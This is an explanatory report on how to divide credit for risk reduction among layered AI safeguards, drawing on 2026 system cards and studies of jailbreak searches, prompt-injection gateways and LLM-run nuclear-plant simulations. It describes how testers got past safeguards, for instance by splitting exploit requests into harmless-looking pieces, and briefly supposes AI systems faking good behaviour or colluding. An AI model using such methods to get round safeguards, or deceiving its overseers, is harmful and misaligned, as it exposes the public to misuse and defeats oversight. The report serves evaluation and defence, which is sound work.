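# Dividing the credit for risk reduction among layered AI safeguards

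## Layered safeguards and the risk they remove together

Companies that sell access to large AI models expect some customers to misuse them, for instance to get help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a power company's network. To guard against this, the large developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, and limit who may use it and for what. Security engineers call this layering of protections defence in depth. An attacker has to get past every layer, so a hole in one need not be a disaster.

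A *layer* is one protection, counted as a unit, and a model's *stack* is all the layers in force around it. People who build, inspect or regulate AI systems often want to know how much of the risk removed by a stack is due to each layer. This is hard to work out because several layers stop the same attempts, and some do little unless another layer is there too. The problem predates today's AI models. In *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, Mell, Shook and Harang (2017) found the depth of a computer network's defences difficult to calculate, since an attacker who can exploit a weakness on one machine can probably exploit the same weakness on the next.

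### From sign-up to answer

Suppose someone wants an AI model to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer system) to use against a hospital.

This person first needs an account. *Access controls* are the rules about who can use what. They include identity checks at sign-up, bans on accounts that have broken the rules, and restricted release, where the developer offers a model or capability only to people it has vetted. The checks are usually light for an ordinary chat product but can be heavy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an announcement about the company's access programme for security professionals, lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. From 1 September 2026, individual members also need a hardware security key.

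Once the person has an account and types the request, *classifiers* screen it. A classifier is a program, separate from the model's own judgement, that scores text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. Some newer classifiers work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using both kinds against cyber misuse. A probe that takes little compute screens the activations for all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A second language model, trained for this task, then examines the escalated conversations, and the decision to block depends on both results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparable system, which pauses the text streaming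 to the user while a separate check runs if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming.

A blocked request can go to another model instead of ending the conversation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June, sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

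If the classifiers let the request through, the model itself may still refuse it. *Refusal training* teaches the model to do this, and includes practice against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or persuade the model to break its rules. Unlike the other layers, refusal training is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, so nobody can switch it off for one customer as they can a classifier. OpenAI trains its model to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards", in the hope that a trick that gets past the model will not also get past the classifier.

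After the model has answered, staff and automated systems review flagged conversations and may ban the account. These layers depend on each other, because a classifier's flag leads to the ban, and the ban is useful only if the same person cannot return under another name. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another dependence between layers, in which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

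### Stacks in use in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, with the same weights, but have different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and its classifiers block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations. In September, vetting was through a verification programme for the life sciences, with one for cybersecurity to follow. The two therefore have the same refusal training but differ in classifiers and access.

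The classifiers fired on all the cyber capability tests that Anthropic ran, and when they fire, Fable falls back to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fable's cyber performance was therefore nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Mythos, with safeguards off, did much better, producing full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built around an old version of the Firefox browser.

Anthropic also reports how the model behaves without its production classifiers, which is about as close as published figures get to measuring the refusal layer alone. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless when testers reached the model directly. The figure was 99.53% with the consumer chat product's system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. That prompt could count as its own layer or as part of the refusal layer. Anyone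 dividing the credit has to decide which before starting, and the choice will affect the shares of credit.

Anthropic lists more protections against chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, access controls on exemptions from those classifiers, a bug bounty (payment for reported holes) with threat intelligence, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. With all of these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". That judgment covers the protections together, and the company gives no figure for what any one of them contributed.

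OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI describes its approach as layered, combining refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption of threats. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

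The public gets Astra with the full set of cyber safeguards. Vetted defenders can get more help through an access tier called Daybreak Blue, though at launch OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates that a flaw is real) under the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol is more instructive here because OpenAI states plainly that Daybreak Blue removes its system-level guardrails and leaves the model's own refusals in place. Without the guardrails, Sol's completion rate on proof-of-concept exploits rises from 5% to 90%. On a set of more aggressive requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model still refuses nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less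 and offers through a further tier called Daybreak Red, completes 95.0% of that same set. The guardrails therefore appear to prevent most completions of the first kind of request but add almost nothing to the model's own refusals on the second. OpenAI ran these tests to find out whether defenders get the help they need, and the figures don't measure harm, but they do suggest that a single measurement can't establish how much a layer contributes.

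Both companies have released more models since. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The arrangement is the same as before. According to the company statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity as well as biomedical research can now apply for Mythos. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk requests in both fields, while Mythos runs without some of those blocks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and that the current models stay available. The change log of OpenAI's Astra system card records two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on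 22 September, and a line of always-on agents powered by Astra a week later.

### Remaining risk and risk reduction

To divide a quantity one has to define it. Fix a model, a period (say a year) and a population of people who might misuse the model in that time. A *combination* S is any selection of the layers, from none to all of them. The *remaining risk* R(S) is the risk left when exactly the layers in S are in force. The *risk reduction* v(S) is the risk with no layers minus the remaining risk:

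v(S) = R(no layers) − R(S)

By this definition, v is zero when there are no layers, and for the full stack it is the total risk reduction that people want to divide. Three layers have eight combinations, and n layers have 2ⁿ, so the list of values grows quickly. Most of these values are also hypothetical, because no company is going to release a frontier model with only an identity check to measure R.

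Developers mostly measure an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that get harmful help past the safeguards. When the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable 5.1, it got useful information on two of them, or 1%. This rate is only a stand-in for catastrophic risk, which depends on who tries in the real world, how often, and how much damage the help would let them do. The risk can be high even at a low rate if a determined group can try thousands of times. If the answers contain nothing the attacker lacked, the risk can be low even when many attempts succeed.

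OpenAI reports that it builds some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For biological weapons, it is also less concerned about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that hypothesis is right, a jailbreak test that counts each such response as a success would overstate the danger.

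Trajectory Labs, an outside firm under contract to Anthropic, tested Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Scored strictly, that is a success rate of zero. In ten sessions, however, the testers split the job into innocent-looking pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions, they ended up with an exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into a weapon. Whether those four sessions should count against Fable's safeguards depends on how much Fable contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided, in which case Fable added little. If that expectation is wrong, Fable made a real contribution to harm that the success rate omits, and recounting the attempts would not reveal it.

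### An invented example

No developer has published R for every combination of its layers, so the example below uses invented numbers. It has three layers, refusal training (T), classifiers (C) and access controls (A), and gives R for all eight combinations. The risk with no layers is set at 100.

| Layers in force | Remaining risk R(S) | Risk reduction v(S) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| T | 40 | 60 |
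| C | 40 | 60 |
| A | 90 | 10 |
| T + C | 25 | 75 |
| T + A | 35 | 65 |
| C + A | 15 | 85 |
| T + C + A | 10 | 90 |

Most people who try to misuse the model ask for what they want fairly directly, and refusal training (T) alone stops them. This removes 60 units of risk and leaves 40, which come from people who know a good jailbreak. Classifiers (C) around a model that would otherwise answer anything also remove 60. But the two layers stop many of the same requests, since either would catch a blunt demand for a nerve agent recipe. Together, T and C remove 75 units. Adding their separate effects would give 120, which is more than the 100 units present at the start.

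Access controls seem weak on their own, reducing risk by only 10. They consist of an identity check at sign-up and a rule that bans any account the classifiers flag. Without classifiers, the rule bans no one, and the identity check only deters a few people who don't want to give their names. Adding access controls to refusal training reduces risk by even less, 5, because the model would have refused some of those people anyway and a refusal in this example doesn't flag the account.

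The same identity check has a different effect when classifiers are also in place. With C alone, the developer can close a flagged account, but its owner opens another the same afternoon and keeps rewording the request until something gets through. Once the developer checks identities, the ban lasts, and persistent attackers lose the repeated attempts they depend on. C and A together remove 85, which is 15 more than the sum of what each removes alone. A difference in either direction between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is usually called an *interaction*.

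### Whose 90 is it?

Together, refusal training, the classifiers and the access controls remove 90 of the 100 units of risk. The question is how much of that reduction to credit to each.

Crediting each layer with the risk it removes on its own doesn't work, because the table's figures of 60, 60 and 10 add up to 130, which doesn't match what the layers remove together. Other rules are to take one layer away from the full stack and measure how far the risk rises, to credit each layer with the reduction it added when it was introduced, or to average that added reduction over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value. These rules give different answers for this table.

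People still ask how much each layer reduces risk, mostly for good reasons. Anyone weighing a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks can readily see the drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign work because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. When a security analyst's legitimate job stalls halfway, the disruption is visible and can be traced to a particular layer. A reviewer would naturally want to compare that disruption with the same layer's benefit.

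Auditors and regulators start with a developer's claim that the overall risk is now acceptable, and have to find out what supports it. If nearly all of the reduction came from one classifier, that classifier deserves most of the testing. More people may soon have to evaluate such claims. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing and auditing, and would let regulators block a release whose risks they find unacceptable.

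AI companies' safety teams have limited staff. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put much of its effort into the classifiers. For Astra, it invested further in the model's own refusals and in safeguards that consider several conversations at once. A team making such a choice wants to know which layer currently removes the most risk and where another month of work would remove the most additional risk.

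## How layers overlap and depend on one another

Written as a formula, the *interaction* between two layers i and j is:

I(i, j) = v(i + j) − v(i) − v(j)

In the invented example, refusal training (T), the classifiers (C) and access controls (A) form three pairs:

| Pair | Removed together | Sum of separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T and C | 75 | 120 | −45 |
| T and A | 65 | 70 | −5 |
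| C and A | 85 | 70 | +15 |

The interaction between two layers is negative when they stop many of the same attempts (*redundancy*) and positive when one layer removes more risk with the other present (*complementarity*).

Redundancy is easy to interpret if each layer blocks the same attempts regardless of which other layers are in force. In that case, adding up the solo contributions (the risk each layer removes when it is the only one) double-counts the attempts that both layers would block, and the interaction corrects for this. The −45 for T and C means that 45 units of risk come from people whom either layer alone would have stopped. The overlap is still useful, because the classifiers would keep stopping those people if a new jailbreak defeated the refusal training.

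On this reading an interaction can never be positive, because the risk that both layers would stop can't be less than zero. It therefore can't explain the +15 for C and A, which arises because each layer changes what the other can do. In the example, the identity check keeps a banned attacker from coming back.

The interaction between two layers also depends on which other layers are in place. With T in place, C adds 15, A adds 5 and the two together add 30, so the interaction between C and A is +10 instead of +15. It is smaller because refusal training already stops some of the persistent attackers whom C and A would have stopped together.

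### Additive and proportional comparisons

T and A are almost independent in proportional terms, although their interaction of −5 looks like mild redundancy. T alone leaves 0.4 of the original risk and A alone leaves 0.9. If A removed a tenth of whatever risk was present, with or without T, the two together would leave 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, close to the 0.35 they leave in the example.

Both descriptions are correct. A tenth of 100 units is 10, but once T has brought the risk down to 40, a tenth is only 4. Two layers that are independent in the proportional sense therefore always remove less risk together than the sum of what each removes alone. For T and A, the expected shortfall is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of the original risk, or 6 units. The actual shortfall is 5, so the pair removes 1 unit more than it would if the layers were independent.

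The interactions in the other two pairs have the same sign on both scales. T and C together leave 25 units, more than the 16 they would leave if they were independent. C and A together leave 15, fewer than the 36 they would leave if independent.

Absolute reductions, such as the number of incidents a layer prevents each year, suit questions about expected harm, while proportional reductions suit claims such as "this classifier cuts successful attacks tenfold". Anyone who calls two layers redundant has to say which scale they are using. The choice of scale also affects how much credit each layer gets, because shares computed on a logarithmic scale, where proportional reductions add up, differ from shares of the absolute reduction.

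### Failures in common

Engineers often approach overlap from the other side and ask how often two layers fail on the same attempt. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attempts that get past each layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when one layer's failure gives no information about whether the other fails, and 1 when the two always fail on the same attempts. The formula is exact for two layers that check the same input in parallel.

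If two layers each fail 10% of the time, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With no correlation, 1% of attempts get past both layers. At a correlation of 0.5, 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, do. Adding the second layer therefore cuts failures tenfold when there is no correlation but by less than half when the correlation is 0.5, although its own failure rate is the same in both cases.

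The gap between independent and correlated failures widens as more safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

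Two layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers are not similar. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a skilled attacker, who beats each layer 55% of the time, and that everyone else beats each layer 5% of the time. Each layer then fails on 10% of attempts overall. Suppose also that, for any given attacker, the two layers fail independently. Both layers still fail on 3.25% of attempts, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all attempts, and the correlation is 0.25. The failures are correlated because some attackers are harder for any layer to stop. Before attributing correlated failures to the design of the layers, an evaluator has to rule out this explanation.

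### Attackers who pick the weaker route

The formula assumes the attempts are fixed, but attackers look for gaps in the safeguards. Suppose there are two routes to the same harmful help, such as a chat product and a programming interface, and an attempt on either succeeds with probability 0.5. The developer can put a guard on each route, which cuts that route's probability to 0.1.

| Guards in force | Success if attackers split evenly | Success if attackers pick the weaker route |
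|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the attackers split evenly between the routes, each guard lowers the risk by 0.2 whether or not the other is there, so the interaction is zero. If they all choose the route where they are more likely to succeed, one guard alone doesn't lower the risk, because they all move to the unguarded route. Both guards together lower it by 0.4, all of which is interaction.

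The guards are the same in both columns, and neither depends on the other technically. They complement each other because attackers can choose their route. In an intermediate case, where half the attackers switch routes and the rest split evenly, a single guard removes 0.1 and the interaction is +0.2. A tester who sends a fixed list of prompts down both routes would credit each guard with 0.2, while a tester who lets attackers choose their route would credit the first guard with nothing.

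The classic evidence that attackers switch methods comes from research on terrorism. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how six policies changed the mix of transnational attacks. Metal detectors in airports reduced skyjackings, but kidnappings, barricade sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade sieges in the long run and increased assassinations.

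*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) gives yearly counts in which skyjackings fell steeply in the three years after airports installed detectors in January 1973, while other hostage-taking rose greatly. The switch probably led to more deaths, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings did. Some attackers later got past the detectors with plastic guns or with bottles of liquid that they claimed was flammable.

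This evidence is limited. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they may displace terrorists to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler do not find pure substitution either, since diplomatic incidents fell along with hijackings. Still, judging the detectors by hijackings alone would have overstated how much violence they prevented.

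### A seven-layer stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study is the most direct measurement of overlap between AI safeguards. Developers often justify stacking safeguards by arguing that different mechanisms fail on different inputs, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier work that had measured this for any pair of safeguards around a language model.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training. Two check the text of the request for improbable or odd-looking strings. A guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, checks both the request and the answer. Two probes read the model's activations at different depths. A system prompt instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, and an aggregator runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the request and goes with the majority of the answers.

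The main attack was an automated search that improved its prompts over many rounds, adapting them to whichever safeguard was in place. It attempted each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark three times.

#### Three meanings of failing together

A question about shared failures can mean three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate each separately. They ask whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past two safeguards by tailoring a prompt to each, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. None of these quantities determines the others. For example, two safeguards might both fail on the same request, but each on a prompt that the other would have caught.

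On the first measure, the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. To see how much of this correlation could come from the attack rather than from weaknesses the safeguards share, the researchers ran the search, which involves chance, repeatedly against the model with no safeguards and compared the lists of requests on which it succeeded. Those lists had an average correlation of 0.620, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded that average, by 0.026 at most. No pair's shared failures could be distinguished from the attack's tendency to succeed on the same requests.

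Most of the correlation seems to come from the requests. Vicuna complies with some more readily than others, whichever safeguard is in place, and this makes the failures correlate, much as the skilled attackers did in the example above. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded with no safeguards, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They conclude that the experiment can't trace the shared failures to any pairing of mechanisms, not that the safeguards are independent.

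For the second measure, the researchers gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes failed on exactly the same prompts, a perfect correlation, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever the model answered. Two other safeguards blocked almost none, while the guard model blocked 786. A perfect correlation between two layers can therefore mean that neither is doing anything, and the only way to find out is to run the same prompts with no safeguards.

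#### The whole stack against its parts

For the third measure, the researchers attacked stacks of safeguards. Because the guard model stops nearly everything, they also tested the other six safeguards together without it. The attack got through this stack on 57.3% of attempts. The expected rate based on the separate tests was 47.3%, the share of requests on which all six safeguards had failed individually.

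Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the safeguards affecting one another when combined. Judging by their own figures, though, part of the gap seems to arise because the search doesn't always give the same result when repeated. The prediction counts a request only if the search succeeded on it in six separate runs. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on 0.74 of requests, with a correlation of 0.620. By the joint-failure formula, both succeed on only about 0.67, so even with no safeguards, combining two separate runs would make the model look about 0.07 safer than it is. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards as small stacks and found similar gaps, between 0.067 and 0.087. A developer who combines separate test results this way will be too optimistic whatever the cause, but the gap isn't good evidence that the safeguards undermine each other.

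The stack's treatment of harmless requests is better evidence of interaction, since no search is involved. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, while the full stack refused 83. The stack therefore refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard would have refused, probably because the system prompt and the aggregator change what the model is asked and some of the other safeguards react to the change.

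#### What the guard model contributes

The attack success rates allow a rough division between the guard model and the other six safeguards:

| Safeguards in force | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.74 |
| Guard model only | 0.03 |
| The other six | 0.573 |
| All seven | 0.023 |

The guard model lowers the attack success rate by about 0.71 on its own and by 0.55 when added to the other six layers. Those six lower it by about 0.17 on their own but by only 0.007 when added to the guard model. The interaction between the guard model and the other six is about −0.16, so the guard model also stops nearly everything the six can stop. The 0.007 is a difference of two successful attacks in 300, which is indistinguishable from zero.

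How much each safeguard contributes depends on the attack, so the table alone is not enough reason to keep the guard model and drop the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a second attack, in which a language model revises its own prompts. It succeeded on 0.22 of attempts with no safeguards and 0.19 with the guard model, so the guard's solo contribution fell from 0.71 against the first attack to about 0.03. The system prompt, which had made no difference to the first attack, reduced the second attack's success rate to 0.07.

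The first attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each request, and the second tried 24. This difference probably explains much of why the second attack did worse against the undefended model, so the success rates of 0.74 and 0.22 don't measure which method is stronger. But trying fewer prompts can't explain why the second attack got past the guard model more than six times as often as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the guard by pointing out that about 81% of the second attack's attempts still fail against it, but about 78% fail with no safeguard at all.

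Vicuna is a small model from 2023, and the study covers one benchmark of single-message requests. Its labels are also noisy. One of the researchers read 618 of the answers and judged more of them harmful than the automated grader had. Using the human labels raised measured attack success by up to 0.06 for some safeguards but didn't change the finding about pairs. The study doesn't establish how correlated the layers around a frontier model are, but its finding that a layer's contribution depends on the attack as well as the stack probably does carry over.

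### The same layer around a different model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. With no safeguards, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests. One of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, up from 30 on Vicuna, but almost the same number got through with the probe as without it, because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all the blocked prompts anyway. Counting blocked requests would therefore have overstated how much protection the probe added.

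Better refusal training can thus remove much of the benefit another layer would add. OpenAI researchers saw this happen on a newer model, GPT-5-Mini. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained the model to follow a system operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. Across 16 tests, the share of cases in which it did so rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

The researchers then added five simple defences to both versions of the model. One repeats the operator's instruction after the user's message, and another spells out the order of priority in the system prompt. The other three use a second copy of the model to judge the answer, rewrite it, or choose the best of four. Most of these defences made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, though some slightly reduced its ability. They added little robustness to the specially trained version and reduced its ability more,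 and some even made it less robust.

Those tests used fixed attacks. When 127 paid testers could keep refining their attempts, they beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the specially trained one on 11.7%. When the trained model also had the monitor, a second copy that judges the answer, the rate fell to 7.1%, so the monitor did help once attackers could adapt. The experiment doesn't show whether the training and the monitor are redundant, because that requires testing all four combinations, and Guo and colleagues didn't have the testers attack the original model with the monitor.

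*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does have all four. It simulates a nuclear power plant whose control room has five operators, all played by the same language model. Attackers send messages over up to ten turns, posing for instance as managers or equipment suppliers, and win if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. One defence is a set of ten guardrails, including a rule that two operators must agree to a serious action. Another is a safety adviser, one of the five operators, which the researchers can switch off.

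Averaged over all conditions, the guardrails lowered attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% when GPT-5.4-mini ran the plant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attack success rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. That rise is well within chance variation for roughly 290 sessions in each group, so the guardrails had no measurable effect with Haiku, harmful or helpful.

The differences are larger when the plant starts in its normal state and the adviser comes into play:

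| Defences in force | Attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

The adviser and the guardrails appear to complement each other with GPT-5.4-mini but interfere with each other with Haiku. With GPT-5.4-mini, the adviser alone removes 8.3 points and the guardrails alone remove 5.6, but together they remove 25.0, an interaction of +11.1. With Haiku, each removes 4.9 points alone, but together they add 4.9 points instead of removing any, an interaction of −14.7.

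Lee and colleagues found a likely reason in the logs. The adviser is a language model, and Haiku in that role approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed. They also suspect that the guardrails depend on operators putting their actions in a form the software recognises, which Haiku did less often.

Each cell of the table covers only 72 sessions from a single random seed, and the researchers wrote new attacks for each model. The interactions have standard errors of roughly 9 and 11 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. When the simulation starts with an accident already under way, the interaction is positive for both models. These figures are a reason to test guardrails again whenever the underlying model changes, but they are too uncertain to establish how the two defences combine.

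Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Each model failed on between 8.7% and 12.1% of them. Fifty attacks beat at least one model, and none beat all four. The failures overlapped about as much as independence predicts, or slightly more. Four independent models with these failure rates would have let about 55 attacks beat at least one of them, and an attack would almost never have beaten all four. The researchers call the failures nearly disjoint, which makes a panel of different models, each with a veto, sound stronger than these results show. The failures were still far less correlated than those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, but the recorded attacks couldn't adapt, and an attacker facing a real panel would look for messages that work on every member.

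A layer may also change a risk that nobody was measuring. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models with a defence against one kind of problem, such as harmful content or leaks of private data, and checked how the defence affected other kinds. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence significantly changed a risk it wasn't meant to affect, usually for the worse. The risk reduction v(S) therefore has to cover all the harms that matter to the person asking. Otherwise, a layer can get credit for reducing one risk while increasing another.

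### Which techniques would fail together

Many methods for keeping future, more capable AI systems safe exist only as proposals or small demonstrations. Researchers can't yet attack them in experiments, so the only way to study their overlap is to reason about when each would fail. Dung and Mai do this for seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm of its own accord. Preventing such harm is a different problem from stopping misuse, and not all of the techniques could be layered around a single model, but the same question arises of whether they would fail together.

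They compare the techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. AI abilities might advance very fast or in jumps. Models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or AI systems might collude. Checking work might be no easier than doing it. Training might generalise in dangerous ways. Narrow training on something like insecure code might make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Finally, a technique might be too burdensome for developers to adopt, a problem known as the "safety tax".

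Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly. The second is a variant that uses ratings from an AI system. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion. If one of those five shared conditions came about, using all three techniques would add little protection over using just one.

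The more expensive techniques do better in theory. Dung and Mai mark Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, as clearly vulnerable only to the safety tax, with two conditions uncertain. They also single out the pairing of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate is vulnerable to five conditions and representation engineering to two, but they share only dangerous generalisation. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to that condition, so combining techniques offers little help against it.

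These marks are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they describe as exploratory and uncertain. Some marks don't match the paper's text. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for AI helpers, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion as problems in the table but allow in the discussion that both may occur. A cross means only that failure is a real possibility under that condition. The table doesn't give the probability of failure or of the condition, and both are needed to calculate a correlation.

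Dung and Mai recommend that research often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of the others, even if it fails more often. The joint-failure formula supports this. Suppose the existing layer fails 10% of the time. If a second layer also fails 10% of the time, and its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, 5.5% of attempts get through both. If the second layer instead fails 30% of the time but independently of the first, only 3% get through, even though that layer fails three times as often when tested alone.

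## Measuring the risk that remains without a layer

Any rule for dividing the credit subtracts one value of R from another, so it needs values of R for stacks with layers missing. Most of those stacks never run, so someone has to decide what "without the layer" means and then estimate the values.

### What "without" can mean

Suppose an engineer switches off a classifier that screens requests. The system must still handle the requests the classifier would have screened. It may pass them straight to the model (*failing open*), block any it can't check (*failing closed*), or send them down a backup path.

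The engineer can also leave the classifier in place and overwrite its verdicts, marking every request as harmful or every request as harmless. The same requests still reach the classifier and the same rules still act on the verdicts, so any change in the outcome comes from the verdicts alone.

Another option is to replace the layer with a weaker version, such as last year's classifier or a list of banned words. This matches the choice many developers face, since few would run a frontier model with no classifier. But it measures only the improvement over the weaker version, so the layer gets less credit as that version gets better.

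Another possible baseline is a system whose developer never built the classifiers and designed the other layers differently as a result. In the invented example, refusal training and access controls leave a risk of 35 and the full stack leaves 10, so comparing the system with and without the classifiers credits them with 25. Had the developer planned to do without classifiers, it might have trained the model harder and vetted more users, reducing the risk to 20. Compared with that alternative, the classifiers removed only 10.

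Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, draw a parallel with statistics. Scrambling a variable in a fitted model is a misleading test of how much it matters, so some methods remove the variable and refit the model. Doing the same for a stack of safeguards would mean redesigning and retraining several layers, which is far too expensive just to get an estimate. Estimating the risk of a stack built without a given layer is therefore mostly a matter of judgement.

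### One classifier, removed in several ways

In a study first released in October 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured how much these readings differ. They experimented on BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built to protect AI agents from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the documents, web pages or output of other programs that an agent reads.

BARBICAN checks text passing between the agent and its tools. Early stages settle the clear cases by matching known patterns and measuring similarity to known kinds of attack. Uncertain cases go to a small neural network, the arbitrator. If the arbitrator doesn't resolve a case, the gateway normally blocks it.

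The researchers put the same 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through every version of the gateway. The unaltered version blocked 80.67% of the attacks and 4.16% of the harmless prompts. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, and 96.82% of those were attacks. The researchers then altered the arbitrator in four ways, which they call deletion, substitution, repair and transplant.

| Operation | What happened to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
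|---|---|---:|
| Deletion | Off, with its prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion | Off, with its prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion | Off, with its prompts sent down the gateway's backup path | 12 |
| Substitution | Verdict fixed at "harmless" | 140 |
| Substitution | Verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Repair | A fault in its input corrected | 55 |
| Transplant | A much stronger classifier in its place | 16 |

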